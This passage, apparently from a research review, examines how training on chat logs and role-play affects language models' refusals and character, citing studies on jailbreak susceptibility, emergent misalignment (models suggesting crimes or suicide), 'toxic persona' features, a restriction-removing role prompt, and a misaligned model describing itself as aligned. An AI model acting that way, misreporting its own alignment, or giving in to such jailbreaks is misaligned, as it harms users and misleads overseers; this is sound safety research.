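These scores come from the same six tests as Tülu 3's, with slightly different settings, so differences of a point or two between the families mean little. The finished 7B Instruct model did better than comparable models such as Qwen 3 8B (78.4) and IBM's Granite 3.3 8B (74.3).

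The amount of WildChat data doesn't determine how safe these models are. The 7B Instruct model was trained on nearly four times as many WildChat prompts as the 7B Think model, yet its safety score after SFT was higher, at 89.5 compared with 65.8. The team started the Instruct model from the Think model after SFT, so the score rose during a second round of training that included much more WildChat data.

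The source of the replies is a more plausible explanation. DeepSeek R1 wrote the training replies to both the Think model's safety prompts and its WildChat prompts, and it may have answered some that another model would have refused. Two other models trained on R1's answers also scored low, at 54.0 for a 7B model and 63.6 for a 32B one. But the Think and Instruct models differ in other ways too. Long reasoning may itself make a model more likely to conclude that it should answer, and these results can't separate that effect from the effect of R1's replies.

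Ettinger and colleagues extended reinforcement learning for the 32B Think model from 750 steps to 2,300, and its safety score rose from 68.8 to 83.6. They released the result as Olmo 3.1 Think. The training data was the same as before, covering maths, coding, precise instructions and general chat but with no safety category, and the reason for the rise is unclear. The increase is about seven times as large as the effect of removing WildChat from Tülu 3, so a finished model's safety score is a poor guide to how a chat log affected it.

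WildChat also supplied some of Olmo 3's prompts for reinforcement learning. In an early set of 57,819 chat prompts, Ettinger and colleagues counted 1,284 appearances of Natsuki, 1,243 of Monika, 1,076 of Sayori and 957 of Yuri. All four are characters from *Doki Doki Literature Club!*, the game that WildChat's most prolific fiction writer returned to thousands of times, so that one person may well be the reason they appeared so often. The team then limited each character to ten examples, which kept Olmo 3 from training on a large amount of *Doki Doki* fan fiction.

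The Olmo 3 team tested adding WildChat to a smaller training mixture. Adding it to 100,000 other examples raised an earlier Olmo model's AlpacaEval score from 5.8 to 19.2, which again suggests that real conversations make a model better at chat. But the comparison covered eight skills and left out safety, so it doesn't show whether WildChat made the model more permissive.

### Would these models write explicit content?

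A high safety score is weak evidence that a model refuses to write erotica. HarmBench, one of the six tests, has categories for cybercrime, weapons, copyright violations, misinformation, harassment, illegal activities and general harm, but none for sexual content. The other tests may include some sexual requests, but these would barely affect the average. If 5% of the prompts in one test asked for explicit content, a model that went from refusing all of them to complying with all of them would lose five points on that test and only 0.8 points on the six-test average.

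This is a serious gap, because almost everything that OpenAI's classifier flags in WildChat is sexual. The tests therefore provide the least information about the behavior that training on the log seems most likely to change. Tülu 3's loss of 2.1 points is compatible with either no change or a large change in how readily it writes erotica.

Although crude, the older 50-prompt test may be more useful here because most of Vicuna's flagged replies in LMSYS-Chat-1M were sexual. Vicuna's 66% may therefore mainly reflect how readily it writes sexual content. But each model has only one overall percentage, so this is an inference from the rest of the log.

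SORRY-Bench, another refusal benchmark, sorts requests into detailed categories and scores sexual content separately. It would suit these models well, but the studies that used it to examine fine-tuning trained their models on other data. Vishnubhotla and colleagues ran its judge program and a separate harmful-content detector on models fine-tuned on Alpaca. The two agreed more closely on larger models than on smaller ones, perhaps because the smaller models' answers were less coherent and harder to judge.

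Even a separate refusal rate for sexual requests wouldn't show how extreme the answers are. It would count a gentle love scene and a violent sexual one equally as compliance. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) measured how extreme the answers were for abusive language, using SORRY-Bench's first five categories and scoring only the replies that weren't refusals. After fine-tuning on Dolly, GPT-4o-mini produced a death threat against a voter and a crude sexual insult, though the original model had written nothing of the kind.

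Lai's role-play requests, graded by how explicit they are, would be a better starting point. Giving a larger set of such requests to versions of Tülu 3 trained with and without WildChat would directly test how the data affects the model's willingness to write erotica.

### Which comparisons isolate the log?

Of these experiments, only Tülu 3's ablation both removes one chat log and nothing else, and measures safety. But the model trained without WildChat had 100,000 fewer examples, so it also trained for less time. A stricter test would replace WildChat with the same number of conversations from another source.

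*Efficiency vs. Alignment* (2025), a study of how fine-tuning affects safety and fairness, used equal-sized training sets for this reason. But its two conversational datasets were UltraChat and UltraFeedback, which other researchers had already cleaned or assembled for training. UltraFeedback includes some ShareGPT prompts, which Lambert and colleagues noted and removed from their own copy, but it is still very different from a raw log. The study therefore doesn't show how training on ShareGPT or WildChat would affect a model.

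Zhao and colleagues twice came close to comparing refusals by models trained on WildChat and on ShareGPT. WildLlama and Vicuna shared training code and settings, so testing both for refusals would have been a fairly good comparison of the two datasets, provided that both models started from Llama 2. The team also fine-tuned separate copies of Llama 2 7B on several datasets, including WildChat and ShareGPT, to see how well each dataset covered the others. But those copies learned to predict users' opening prompts rather than chatbots' replies, so testing them for refusals would make little sense.

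ShareGPT is now harder to study in this way because some developers avoid it. Lambert and colleagues used WildChat instead of ShareGPT in Tülu 3 because ShareGPT's users had never agreed to let anyone train models on their conversations. Ai2's previous mixture, Tülu 2, included ShareGPT. Llama 3.1 8B trained on that mixture had a safety score of 70.7, compared with 93.1 for Tülu 3 after SFT. Ai2 had also changed most of the other data and added far more safety examples, so the difference shouldn't be attributed to ShareGPT.

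Comparisons between companies' finished models are even less useful for identifying the effect of chat logs. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) reports that Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 complied with about 70% of a set of clearly harmful requests, while other companies' models behaved very differently. The companies haven't published their safety training data, so outsiders can't tell whether Mistral's model is permissive because of chat logs, too little safety training, or something else.

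## Does training on role-play weaken refusals or change the assistant's character?

Training a model on role-play can weaken its refusals, even when the role-play contains nothing sexual. In *Beware of Your Po!*, Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained a separate copy of Llama-3-8B-Instruct to play each of 95 characters. The original model refused 98.46% of a set of harmful requests, and the trained copies refused 74.78% on average.

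It is less clear whether training on role-play also changes a model's character when nobody has asked it to play a role. Training models on harmful advice has produced such changes, but searches found no study that trained a model on erotica or consensual sexual role-play and then tested its character.

### One model per character

Zhao, Hu and colleagues, who are not the WildChat team, took their data from RoleBench, a collection of questions with answers in the style of characters such as Stephen Hawking, Gaston from Disney's *Beauty and the Beast*, and Po from *Kung Fu Panda*. RoleBench's makers wrote a profile of each character and had language models produce the dialogue. The data is scripted character dialogue rather than erotica, and none of it comes from chat logs.

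The training made the copies better at their roles, raising a score for word overlap with reference answers from 19.62 to 27.32. To measure refusals, the team gave each copy the 520 harmful requests in the AdvBench benchmark and had GPT-4o check whether each reply explicitly rejected the request.

The results behind the average vary widely by character. Of the ten characters the team examined more closely, the villains refused least. The last column of this table shows results with the team's remedy, which the next part explains.

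| Character | Refusal rate after training | Training examples marked harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Freddy Krueger, a killer from horror films | 23.50% | 40.38% |
| Gaston | 44.70% | 41.27% |
| Stephen Hawking | 88.90% | 19.67% |
| Queen Catherine | 94.00% | 27.23% |

Some of the average drop in refusals may come from fine-tuning itself, since training on harmless data can also weaken them. But the character also seems to matter a great deal, because the copy trained as Freddy Krueger refused much less often than the one trained as Queen Catherine, even though both went through the same kind of training.

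However, the test counts explicit refusals, not harmful answers. If the Freddy Krueger copy answers a request for bomb instructions with only a threat, that doesn't count as a refusal, even though the answer contains no instructions. The figures may therefore overstate the harm, especially for villains, who would rarely decline politely.

The copies of Llama also became easier to jailbreak. Across five kinds of attack, the refusal rate for ten characters fell from 78.80% to 46.10%. Copies of Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B became slightly more resistant, but Zhao, Hu and colleagues think this was because the training had made them worse at reading the ciphers and code that some attacks use to hide a request.

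Unlike this data, a chat log mixes thousands of roles with requests for code and cover letters, so a model trained on it may be less likely to take on any one character. But some roles in a log, such as WildChat's "Narotica" prompt, exist only to remove restrictions, which makes them more like Freddy Krueger than Stephen Hawking.

### Holding the model near its original behavior

The team's remedy is Safety-Aware Role-Play Fine-Tuning (SaRFT). Its first step is to find the training examples that are most likely to damage refusals, using the original model under three conditions:

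- with no instructions;
- with a prompt that describes the role;
- with the same role prompt plus orders to be disrespectful and dishonest, and to answer every question regardless of morals or law.

For each question *x* and in-character answer *y*, the method computes two scores:

$$S_R = \log P_R(y \mid x) - \log P_0(y \mid x) \qquad S_U = \log P_U(y \mid x) - \log P_0(y \mid x)$$

Here *P* is the probability that the original model gives to the answer with the role prompt (*R*), with the unsafe prompt (*U*) or with no instructions (0). The method marks an example as harmful when

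$$S_U > S_R$$

Suppose an answer has a log-probability of −60 with no instructions, −45 with the role prompt and −42 with the unsafe prompt. Its score is 15 for the role prompt and 18 for the unsafe prompt, so the method marks it as harmful. The −60 is subtracted in both scores and cancels out, so the method only compares −45 with −42. It marks every answer that is more likely with the unsafe prompt than with the role prompt alone.

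With this method, nobody has to read the data and decide what is dangerous. But "harmful" is a loose label for what it finds, since it marked a fifth of the Stephen Hawking examples. Zhao, Hu and colleagues read some of the marked answers and found that Gaston's were more abrasive and exaggerated than the rest of his data. Hawking's marked answers showed fewer signs of the character than his unmarked ones, so playing Hawking faithfully may help a model stay safe.

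The second step is to train on all the examples, with a penalty for changing too much on the marked ones:

$$L = -\sum_{D} \log Q(y \mid x) \;+\; \lambda \sum_{D_h} Q(y \mid x)\,\bigl[\log Q(y \mid x) - \log P_0(y \mid x)\bigr]$$

*Q* is the probability under the model being trained, *D* is the whole training set and *D*ₕ is the marked part. The first sum is the ordinary fine-tuning loss. (The paper prints it with an extra factor of *Q*, apparently by mistake.) The second sum is based on the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the new model's probabilities have moved from the original's, and *λ* sets its weight. The marked examples appear in both sums, so the model still learns the character from them, but the second sum keeps it closer to its original behavior.

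This table gives average refusal rates for the ten characters on three sets of harmful requests.

| Model | Before training | After plain training | After SaRFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 95.06% | 72.97% | 87.08% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 94.31% | 81.31% | 91.98% |
| Gemma-2-9B-it | 98.10% | 91.44% | 95.15% |

For Llama, the remedy prevented about 64% of the loss, and the role-play score was no worse than after plain training (26.91 against 26.62). Gemma lost much less than Llama from plain training, so Llama's fall from 98.46% to 74.78% isn't typical of every model. The team tested no model with more than 9 billion parameters.

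Most of SaRFT's benefit seems to come from the penalty, though its method of choosing examples also helps. Applying the penalty to the same number of randomly chosen examples raised Llama's refusal rate to 82.86%, which is 9.89 points above plain training and about 70% of SaRFT's 14.11-point gain. Two other selection methods, one of which compares the examples' gradients, did no better than random choice.

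The team also tried ROSE, a method that changes word selection during generation and leaves the trained model unchanged. It kept the refusal rate at 94.48% but lost more than half of the improvement in role-play. SaRFT is probably the better choice for playing a convincing villain, though ROSE might suit someone who mainly wants a safe assistant.

### What counts as persona drift?

People can mean different things when they say that a model's character has changed.

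A model that talks like a pirate because a user asked it to is following instructions, not drifting. A role can still weaken refusals, but only while the prompt that sets it is in place. When Zhao, Hu and colleagues gave the original Llama a role along with unsafe requests, its refusal rate on one set of requests fell from 91.40% to 63.30% without any training.

**Slipping within a long conversation** happens when a model gradually moves away from its usual character without being asked to. An assistant might keep flirting after the user has gone back to asking about tax. The model's weights haven't changed, so a new conversation starts with the usual character. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (Costa and Vicente, 2026) reports that Lu and colleagues found a direction in a model's internal activity that tracks how strongly it expresses its default assistant character. Measuring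 activity along this direction could help detect slips. But if a developer trains a new model on a logged conversation that contains a slip, the new model learns from it.

**Persona drift** is a lasting change that training causes in the character a model shows when nobody has asked it to play a role. To detect it, a researcher has to ask the model ordinary questions without a role prompt, before and after training, and compare the answers.

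Training a model to play a character doesn't necessarily change much about what it internally treats as true. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (Sturgeon, Africa and Black, 2026) trained Llama 3.3 70B on 300 in-character answers for each of 15 characters, such as Charles Darwin. It then gave the models false claims that the character would have believed, such as that an invisible "aether" carries light. A probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity, scored how far each model treated the claims as true, on a scale where false statements average 0 and true ones average 1.

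| Training | Change in probe score | Claims defended when challenged |
|---|---|---|
| In-character answers (SFT) | +0.05 | 14.2% |
| Open Character Training | +0.124 | 62.3% |
| Harmful advice | +0.28 | 56% |

The models trained on in-character answers gave the character's identity 98.4% of the time, but their internal representation of what was true barely changed. Open Character Training changed the models more. It is a more thorough method that also uses preference training and has the model describe itself as the character. The harmful-advice row uses different false claims, many about historical atrocities, so it is only roughly comparable with the other rows.

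This is mildly reassuring about ordinary role-play data, but it doesn't directly test persona drift. Sturgeon and colleagues kept the role prompt in place when they tested the models trained on characters, and they measured beliefs about facts rather than kindness or honesty. The probe may also not measure belief exactly, but something slightly different, such as how likely a statement is to appear in text.

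The type and amount of training probably matter too. *Objective Matters* (Vennemeyer et al., 2026) reports that the choice of training objective makes little difference to safety when there is little training, but becomes a main influence on the stability of the model's persona as training increases. A small experiment that finds no drift may therefore not predict what happens when a developer trains on hundreds of thousands of logged conversations.

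### Emergent misalignment and persona features

The clearest cases of persona drift come from research on emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow kind of harmful data makes a model behave badly in general. Betley and colleagues discovered this in 2025, when they trained GPT-4o to write insecure code and the model began giving malicious answers to questions unrelated to code.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI found the same effect when they trained models on wrong advice about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects, with 6,000 examples for each subject (*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, 2025). After training on bad car advice, GPT-4o suggested robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme to a user who needed money quickly.

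They then looked for the cause inside the model. A sparse autoencoder is a tool that splits a model's internal activity into a large number of "features", each of which tends to become active on a recognizable kind of text. The team's had 2.1 million of them. The search went in steps:

1. Run the model on 44 test questions before and after the harmful training, and measure how active each feature is.
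2. Keep the 1,000 features whose activity rose most.
3. Artificially strengthen each of these in the original model to see whether it starts giving malicious answers, and weaken it in the misaligned model to see whether it stops.
4. Read the texts that activate the features that pass this test.

The feature with the strongest effect, which the team calls the "toxic persona", is most active on quotations from morally questionable characters and on jailbreaks that tell a chatbot to take on a persona. Wang and colleagues think a model learns many characters from its original training text, including nasty ones. If a developer then trains it on harmful advice, strengthening a nasty character is an easy way to make that advice more probable. The character's other habits then also show up in answers to unrelated questions.

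*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) reports similar features in four open models. Harmful training strengthened features for jailbreaks, sarcasm, manipulation and role-play, and weakened those for refusals and for the model's identity as an assistant. Strengthening one jailbreak feature in Gemma 3 27B made 62% of the model's answers misaligned, compared with at most 35% after harmful training.

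Wang and colleagues used the chat logs in LMSYS-Chat-1M to see which conversations activate these features. The conversations that most strongly activated the toxic persona feature included a role-play with an unethical career counselor and requests to make jokes more offensive. The team's descriptions of four of the ten features that most affected misalignment mention fiction.

This doesn't mean that training on fiction makes a model malicious, because training on a text doesn't necessarily strengthen the features that are active on it. If the prompt asks for a cruel villain, the model can already assign high probability to cruel lines, so training on such lines doesn't have to make it crueler in other contexts.

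### Does it matter that the user asked?

There is some evidence that training on harmful outputs does less damage when the user asks for them in the prompt. When Betley and colleagues changed the training examples so that users asked for insecure code, the model didn't become broadly misaligned. The code was just as insecure, but writing it no longer suggested that the assistant was malicious. Most role-play in chat logs is similar, because the user has asked for it.

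Training on role-play may affect how a model behaves elsewhere, even when users asked for the role-play. For example, a model trained on romances in which users wanted a controlling lover could carry some of that attitude into advice about a real relationship. *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026) didn't test this case, but its results make it more plausible. It trained models on examples that were acceptable in their own context, then tested them in contexts where the same behavior was wrong. The rate of misaligned answers rose from 0.6–3.4% to 29.2–51.1% on questions of gender equality, and from at most 2.4% to 11.9–31.2% on privacy.

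Training a model to comply with everything may also change its character. OpenAI trained a "helpful-only" version of GPT-4o on data without refusals, then rewarded it for answering every query. Wang and colleagues found that this version gave misaligned answers 7% of the time. In about half of these, it recommended suicide to a user who had asked an ordinary question about a problem in their life. *(Mis)generalization of Helpful-Only Fine-tuning* notes that nobody had carefully studied the side effects of such training before.

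This worrying result may not apply to hobbyists who delete refusals from their data. OpenAI's model had learned to answer requests for cruel insults and instructions for self-harm, and such requests are rare in ShareGPT. Its training also went much further than deleting some refusals.

The amount of harmful data also matters. In mixtures of right and wrong answers, Wang and colleagues found misalignment when 25% of the health advice was wrong, or 75% of the code was insecure. The toxic persona feature became more active when only 5% of the data was harmful. About a tenth of WildChat's English conversations ask for explicit content, but these thresholds apply to them only if erotica affects a model the way harmful advice does, which nobody seems to have shown.

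The effect is also easy to reverse. About 120 examples of secure code were enough to remove nearly all the misalignment from a model that had learned to write insecure code. A developer who mixes a chat log with plenty of ordinary helpful answers may therefore unintentionally prevent much of this drift.

### Can harmful training damage the ability to play characters?

Costa and Vicente propose that harmful training both pushes the assistant towards a darker character and degrades the model's ability to represent different characters and keep them apart. They call this degradation "persona-model collapse".

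In one study, four models answered 30 questions about morality while playing 100 characters, such as a tour guide who specializes in Himalayan plants. Each model answered every question ten times in each role, giving a number from 0 to 5. The study compared the original models with copies trained on insecure code and copies trained on secure code.

The copies trained on insecure code gave cruder answers. GPT-4o chose 0 or 5 for 19% of its answers before training, 48% after training on secure code, and 73% after training on insecure code. The answers also became less consistent. Costa and Vicente measure consistency as

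$$R = \frac{1}{\bar{\sigma}}$$

where *σ̄* is the average standard deviation of repeated answers to the same question in the same role. *R* fell by 75% on average after training on insecure code, which corresponds to a spread about four times as large.

But *R* also fell by 60% after training on secure code, so ordinary fine-tuning accounts for much of the inconsistency. The characters' average answers moved further apart, so "collapse" is a slightly misleading name for the behavior. The models seem to have turned the characters into caricatures instead of making them alike.

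The better evidence that the characters became less distinct comes from the internal activity of one model, Qwen3-235B. Costa and Vicente recorded this activity for 1,000 characters and measured how many independent directions the differences between them covered. Training on insecure code lowered this number in the final layer by 10.5% compared with the original model, while training on secure code lowered it by about 3.5%. Averaged over all 94 layers, the two trained copies differed by only about half a percentage point, so the proposal is interesting but far from established.

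If it is right, training a model on harmful material to improve its villains might make them worse, even though hobbyists hoped that darker stories would make a model a better storyteller. But insecure code is different from fiction, and training on well-written dark fiction could have the opposite effect.

### Human-written text and model-written replies

Vetter and colleagues also asked where misaligned characters come from and whether text written by people can bring them out. They measured how strongly each of a million web documents activated the features that cause misalignment. The documents that activated them most strongly often described villains, domination or manipulation. Few documents with adult content activated the features, but those that did activated them strongly. Some of these were about dark role-play or coerced submission, and others were advertisements with urgent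 sales language. This suggests that any link is with cruelty and coercion more than with sex.

The team then trained models on the documents, after selecting 1,000 for each of three features. A language model wrote a matching user prompt for each document, so that the document became the reply. GPT-4o-mini removed leftover web formatting but kept the original content and tone. In another version, GPT-4o-mini used each document only as inspiration and wrote a new prompt and reply. The results for Gemma 3 27B show the difference:

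| Training replies | Misaligned answers | Incoherent answers |
|---|---|---|
| Human-written documents about villains, domination and similar themes | 4.58% | 32.08% |
| Model-written replies based on the same documents | 10.42% | 9.58% |
| Subtly harmful medical advice, also model-written | 35.00% | 5.42% |

Training on the human-written documents mostly made the model incoherent. The model-written replies caused clearer misalignment, though much less than bad medical advice did. Pairs made from documents that activated a feature in Gemma 3 also caused misalignment in Gemma 2.

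Both versions had the prompt-and-reply form, so that form alone can't explain the difference between them. A model had written the replies in only one version, which probably also made them read more like an assistant's answers. Vetter and colleagues leave open whether the structure of the replies or some other property of model-written text matters. To find out, someone would have to train a model on harmful answers that people had written in the style of an assistant.

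Wang and colleagues' tests of human-written data support the same conclusion. After training on this data, GPT-4o became noticeably misaligned only when it also became incoherent, and the toxic persona feature was not very active. When they had GPT-4o lightly rewrite the human answers, both the misalignment and the incoherence decreased. Human text may be so unlike what these models normally write that a short round of training disrupts them before it changes their character.

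Chat logs resemble the version that caused misalignment, because a model wrote the replies, mostly in an assistant's style. Human-written documents did not cause misalignment, but that is only weak evidence that training on WildChat won't. The result is more relevant to role-play that people wrote with each other on forums.

The content of the training pairs still matters. After training on pairs that GPT-4o-mini wrote from random documents, Gemma 3 gave misaligned answers 3.96% of the time, compared with 10.42% for the selected ones. A log in which most conversations are about homework and code should therefore be much less risky than 1,000 pairs chosen for their dark themes. Any effect would probably come from the cruelest role-plays and the jailbreaks that the chatbot went along with, rather than from love scenes.

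### Has anyone tested erotica?

The closest experiment is about swearing. In *Profanity causes emergent misalignment, but with qualitatively different results than insecure code*, a researcher who writes as megasilverfist had a model rewrite answers about Wikipedia topics with frequent swear words, without changing the facts. After training on the roughly 2,000 examples that passed a check for other problems, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct swore in reply to unrelated questions and often became rude, selfish or politically radical.

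An automatic judge gave many of these answers very low scores for alignment, but it seemed to penalize swearing even when told not to. megasilverfist read the 75 lowest-rated answers and found only 10 that were clearly malicious. In one, the model demanded help finding a woman who had left it. Most of the others sounded like a person who swears a lot, not like the cartoonish villain that training on insecure code produces. This is a case of persona drift from material that isn't harmful in itself, though the evidence comes from one small model and rests largely on one person's judgment.

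megasilverfist had planned to begin with sexually explicit content, but many of the suitable models didn't refuse it often enough for the experiment. A later list of plans in *megasilverfist's shortform* includes a comparison of profanity, sexual content and instructions for piracy, without a result for sexual content. Until somebody runs such an experiment, the link between erotica and persona drift remains untested.

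If training on erotica works like training on profanity, the model might become flirtatious or overly intimate without becoming malicious. The usual tests for emergent misalignment would probably miss this, because they check for harmful or illegal answers. Users would still have good reason to object if they asked for help with a cover letter and got a flirtatious reply.

A fair test would train one copy of a model on consensual erotic role-play from a chat log and another on the same amount of non-sexual role-play, then ask both ordinary questions with no role prompt. The researchers should judge the models by their answers rather than by how the models describe themselves. In *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026) trained a model on harmful legal advice and asked it each question ten times. It gave at least one harmful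 answer to 92% of the questions. But when they asked whether it was more like a description of an aligned AI or a misaligned one, it chose the aligned one every time.

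## What happens when the logs supply prompts for preference training?

When a developer uses logged prompts for preference training, the effect on refusals seems to depend more on who judges the replies than on the prompts. Models trained on pairs of replies judged by other models have mostly kept their refusals, but training on the votes of the people who wrote the prompts has made models much less safe.

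### From a logged prompt to a pair of replies

Once several models have answered a logged prompt, a person or another model picks the better reply. DPO then widens the gap between the chosen reply and the rejected one. As Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024) explain in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, it trains the new model to minimise a loss, averaged over all the pairs, which can be written as:

$$L = -\log \sigma\bigl(\beta\,[\Delta(y_c) - \Delta(y_r)]\bigr), \qquad \Delta(y) = \log Q(y \mid x) - \log P_0(y \mid x)$$

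Here *x* is the prompt and *y* is a reply, with the subscript *c* for the chosen reply and *r* for the rejected one. *Q* is the probability the model being trained gives a reply, and *P*₀ is the probability given by a frozen copy made before training, so Δ measures how much training has raised or lowered the reply's log-probability. The function *σ* maps any number to one between 0 and 1, and a larger *β* keeps the model closer to the frozen copy.

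At the start, the model and its copy are identical, so Δ is 0 for both replies and the loss is 0.69. Suppose that *β* is 0.1, and that training raises the log-probability of the chosen reply by 5 and lowers that of the rejected reply by 5. The input to *σ* becomes 0.1 × (5 + 5) = 1, and the loss falls to 0.31. Lowering the rejected reply's log-probability by 10 and leaving the chosen reply's unchanged would give the same loss. A model can therefore learn to avoid the rejected kind of reply without becoming more likely to write the chosen kind.

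Some developers build preference pairs without judging the replies. About a fifth of the preference prompts for Olmo 3's Think models came from WildChat, and the team had Qwen 3 32B write the chosen replies and the much smaller Qwen 3 0.6B write the rejected ones. If a WildChat user had asked for a love scene, whether training favored writing it or refusing depended on which Qwen model was more likely to write it.

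### How one prompt can teach opposite lessons

Take an invented prompt: "Write a scene in which two rival beekeepers admit that they love each other."

| Chosen reply | Rejected reply | What the model learns |
|---|---|---|
| A scene that ends with a kiss | "I'm sorry, but I can't write romantic content." | To write the romance |
| "I'm sorry, but I can't write romantic content." | A scene that ends with a kiss | To refuse it |
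| A scene that ends with a shy handshake | A scene that ends with a kiss | To write a tamer romance |

A count of romance prompts in the preference data would be the same in all three cases. In the last one, neither reply is a refusal, so the pair provides no direct training signal about refusing. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025) make the more general point in *What's In My Human Feedback?* that a set of pairs can reveal a preference only about things that differ between the two replies. If every model the developer uses writes the scene, the judge never has a refusal to choose.

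In *AI vs. Human Judgment of Content Moderation*, Pasch (2025) found that model judges rated refusals on ethical grounds significantly more favourably than human users did, but found no such difference for technical refusals, such as a chatbot explaining that it has no current data. A developer who replaces human judges with a model would therefore probably get more pairs in which the refusal is preferred.

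### Why does Olmo 3 write about lighthouse keepers?

Preference training might also explain why a model trained on a lot of fan fiction seldom writes any unprompted. In *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, Hamilton and Mimno (2026) searched the data that Ai2 used to train Olmo 3 after the base model stage and found 78,958 stories, 59,276 of them derived from WildChat. The main topics included fan fiction about Japanese media, video games and American cartoons, and several topics often featured crude humour and adult content. Yet Hamilton and Mimno report that Olmo 3 doesn't typically write such content itself.

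They asked four models for a story in five slightly different ways, such as "Write a story" and "Please tell a story", and repeated each request 1,000 times per model. The models were the 7-billion-parameter Olmo Think model, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and GPT-5.4-Mini. Of the 20,000 stories, 88.3% contained at least one of 11 words:

- the names Elias, Mara and Elara;
- the occupations keeper, clockmaker, baker, fisherman, librarian, mayor and conductor;
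- the setting, a lighthouse.

The word "lighthouse" appeared in 51.2% of the stories, and 56% of Claude's were titled "The Lighthouse Keeper's Secret". The models differed mainly in the names they used most often, which were Elias for Gemini, Mara for GPT and Elara for Olmo.

Hamilton and Mimno chose the 11 words because they were common in these stories, so we would expect them to be rarer elsewhere. But that can't explain differences this large. "Elias" was about 900 times as frequent as in a collection of 2,700 contemporary novels. Nor were the words common in Olmo 3's training data, where only 3.8% of the post-training stories contained any of them. They were more common in the later stages of training:

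| Training stage | Stories | Share with at least one of the 11 words |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 68,674 | 3.0% |
| Preference training (DPO) | 6,876 | 8.0% |
| Reinforcement learning | 3,408 | 10.9% |

Only 2.6% of the stories derived from WildChat contained such words, but there are so many WildChat stories that this 2.6% still makes up about half of all the stories with such words.

Hamilton and Mimno suggest that the later training teaches models to avoid copyrighted characters and adult content, which leads them to favour the "safest" stories they have seen. They didn't test this explanation, but it fits the DPO formula. If judges keep rejecting racy stories and fan fiction, those become less likely and other outputs become more likely, which could include tales of kindly lighthouse keepers.

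However, there are other possible explanations. Where the data contained pairs, words were counted only in the chosen replies. DPO trains a model on the difference between two replies, so we can infer little from the 8.0% unless the rejected replies contained fewer lighthouses. Different models also wrote the replies for different stages, and some of those models may already have tended to write about lighthouses.

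Much of the fan fiction in WildChat responds to prompts that name the characters, unlike "Write a story." A model could write about Elias by default and still write *Doki Doki* fan fiction when asked. Hamilton and Mimno mention similar behavior with more complex prompts, but their experiment used only simple ones, so it provides little evidence about whether Olmo 3 would refuse a request for adult fiction.

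The count of stories is also uncertain, as some of the 59,276 are probably not stories. On a test set, a quarter of the passages their classifier labelled as fiction were not fiction. If all the WildChat stories came from the 7B Think model's SFT data, they would make up 71% of its WildChat examples, about twice the share of fiction that Gupta and colleagues found in WildChat's English conversations. Mislabelled passages wouldn't change the main finding about what the models write.

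A direct test would be to ask Olmo 3 for stories after each stage of training and see when the lighthouses become common. Comparing the chosen and rejected stories would help show whether the preferences were responsible.

### When the people asking also vote

Chatbot Arena, the public comparison site that LMSYS ran, collects a very different kind of judgment. Visitors compare two models and learn which ones they were only after voting, and they can also vote for a tie or "both are bad", according to *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026). *Chatbot Arena* (2024) reports that the site had collected about 240,000 votes from more than 90,000 people by January 2024.

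A paid annotator can decide that a good assistant should decline a request for erotica, but the visitor who typed the request presumably wants the erotica.

Visitors vote against refusals by a wide margin. Pasch (2025), in *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction*, examined 49,938 Arena comparisons, each with a single prompt and two replies. Pasch labelled 3,500 replies by hand and used them to train a classifier to label the rest. The classifier was right 88% of the time.

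| Type of reply | Won | Lost | Tied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary answer | 36% | 33% | 31% |
| Answer with an ethical disclaimer | 38% | 34% | 28% |
| Technical refusal | 16% | 46% | 39% |
| Ethical refusal | 8% | 51% | 41% |

Ethical refusals won only 4% of the time in votes against ordinary answers. Answers that gave a warning and then completed the task won much more often, so a model trained on these votes might stop refusing but still add disclaimers. Longer refusals won more often than short ones.

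OpenAI's moderation classifier had not flagged 70% of the prompts that drew ethical refusals. Many of these were ambiguous or minor requests, such as jokes or questions about cheating in a video game, so some votes against the refusals were reasonable objections to over-refusal. Visitors were somewhat more tolerant of refusals when the classifier had flagged the prompt. Refusals won 15% of the time for prompts about illegal activity but only 5% of the time for sexual prompts, or about two wins in 42 refusals.

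Movva and colleagues provide better evidence about sexual content. They used a sparse autoencoder to find recurring differences between the two replies in a pair, had a language model describe each difference, and estimated its effect on the vote, controlling for reply length. In the Arena data, refusing lowered a reply's win rate by 31 percentage points, and avoiding sexual or intimate role-play and descriptions lowered it by 14 points.

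The second effect remained when they removed every pair that contained an explicit refusal. In the beekeeper example, Arena's voters prefer the kiss to the apology, and when both models write the scene, they also tend to prefer the more intimate version. Training on such votes could therefore make a model's romances more sexual even if the model had never refused to write them. But this is a correlation, and the more intimate replies may also have been better written or closer to what the prompt asked for.

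Other groups of judges prefer refusals. In HH-RLHF, a set of comparisons from Anthropic, replies that complied with violent or illegal requests instead of refusing had a win rate 14 points lower. A developer who mixes HH-RLHF with Arena votes trains the model on conflicting preferences about the same kind of request.

Arena's visitors chose to spend their time comparing chatbots, so they may not be typical either. WildChat's users couldn't vote, but *RAW* uses conversations from WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M to estimate whether a refusal made people less likely to send another message. It compares conversations in which the same model refused one prompt and answered a nearly identical one. There was enough data for a precise estimate for 13 combinations of a model and a set of conversations. In seven of them, a refusal reduced the likelihood of another message by 3 to 17 percentage points. The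 other six showed no clear effect.

Whether someone continues a conversation is a poor substitute for a vote, because people also continue when they are annoyed. For GPT-3.5, the estimate suggested that users sent more messages after a refusal, which *RAW* attributes to persistent users retrying the request. Overall, though, the results suggest that training a model to keep people talking would also tend to make it refuse less often.

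### Copying the winning answers

The simplest way to use votes is to train on the winners and ignore the losers. Zheng and colleagues did this by training Llama 2 7B on their upvoted conversations, which raised its MT-bench score from 3.95 to 5.86 and its MMLU score from 42.4% to 45.0%.

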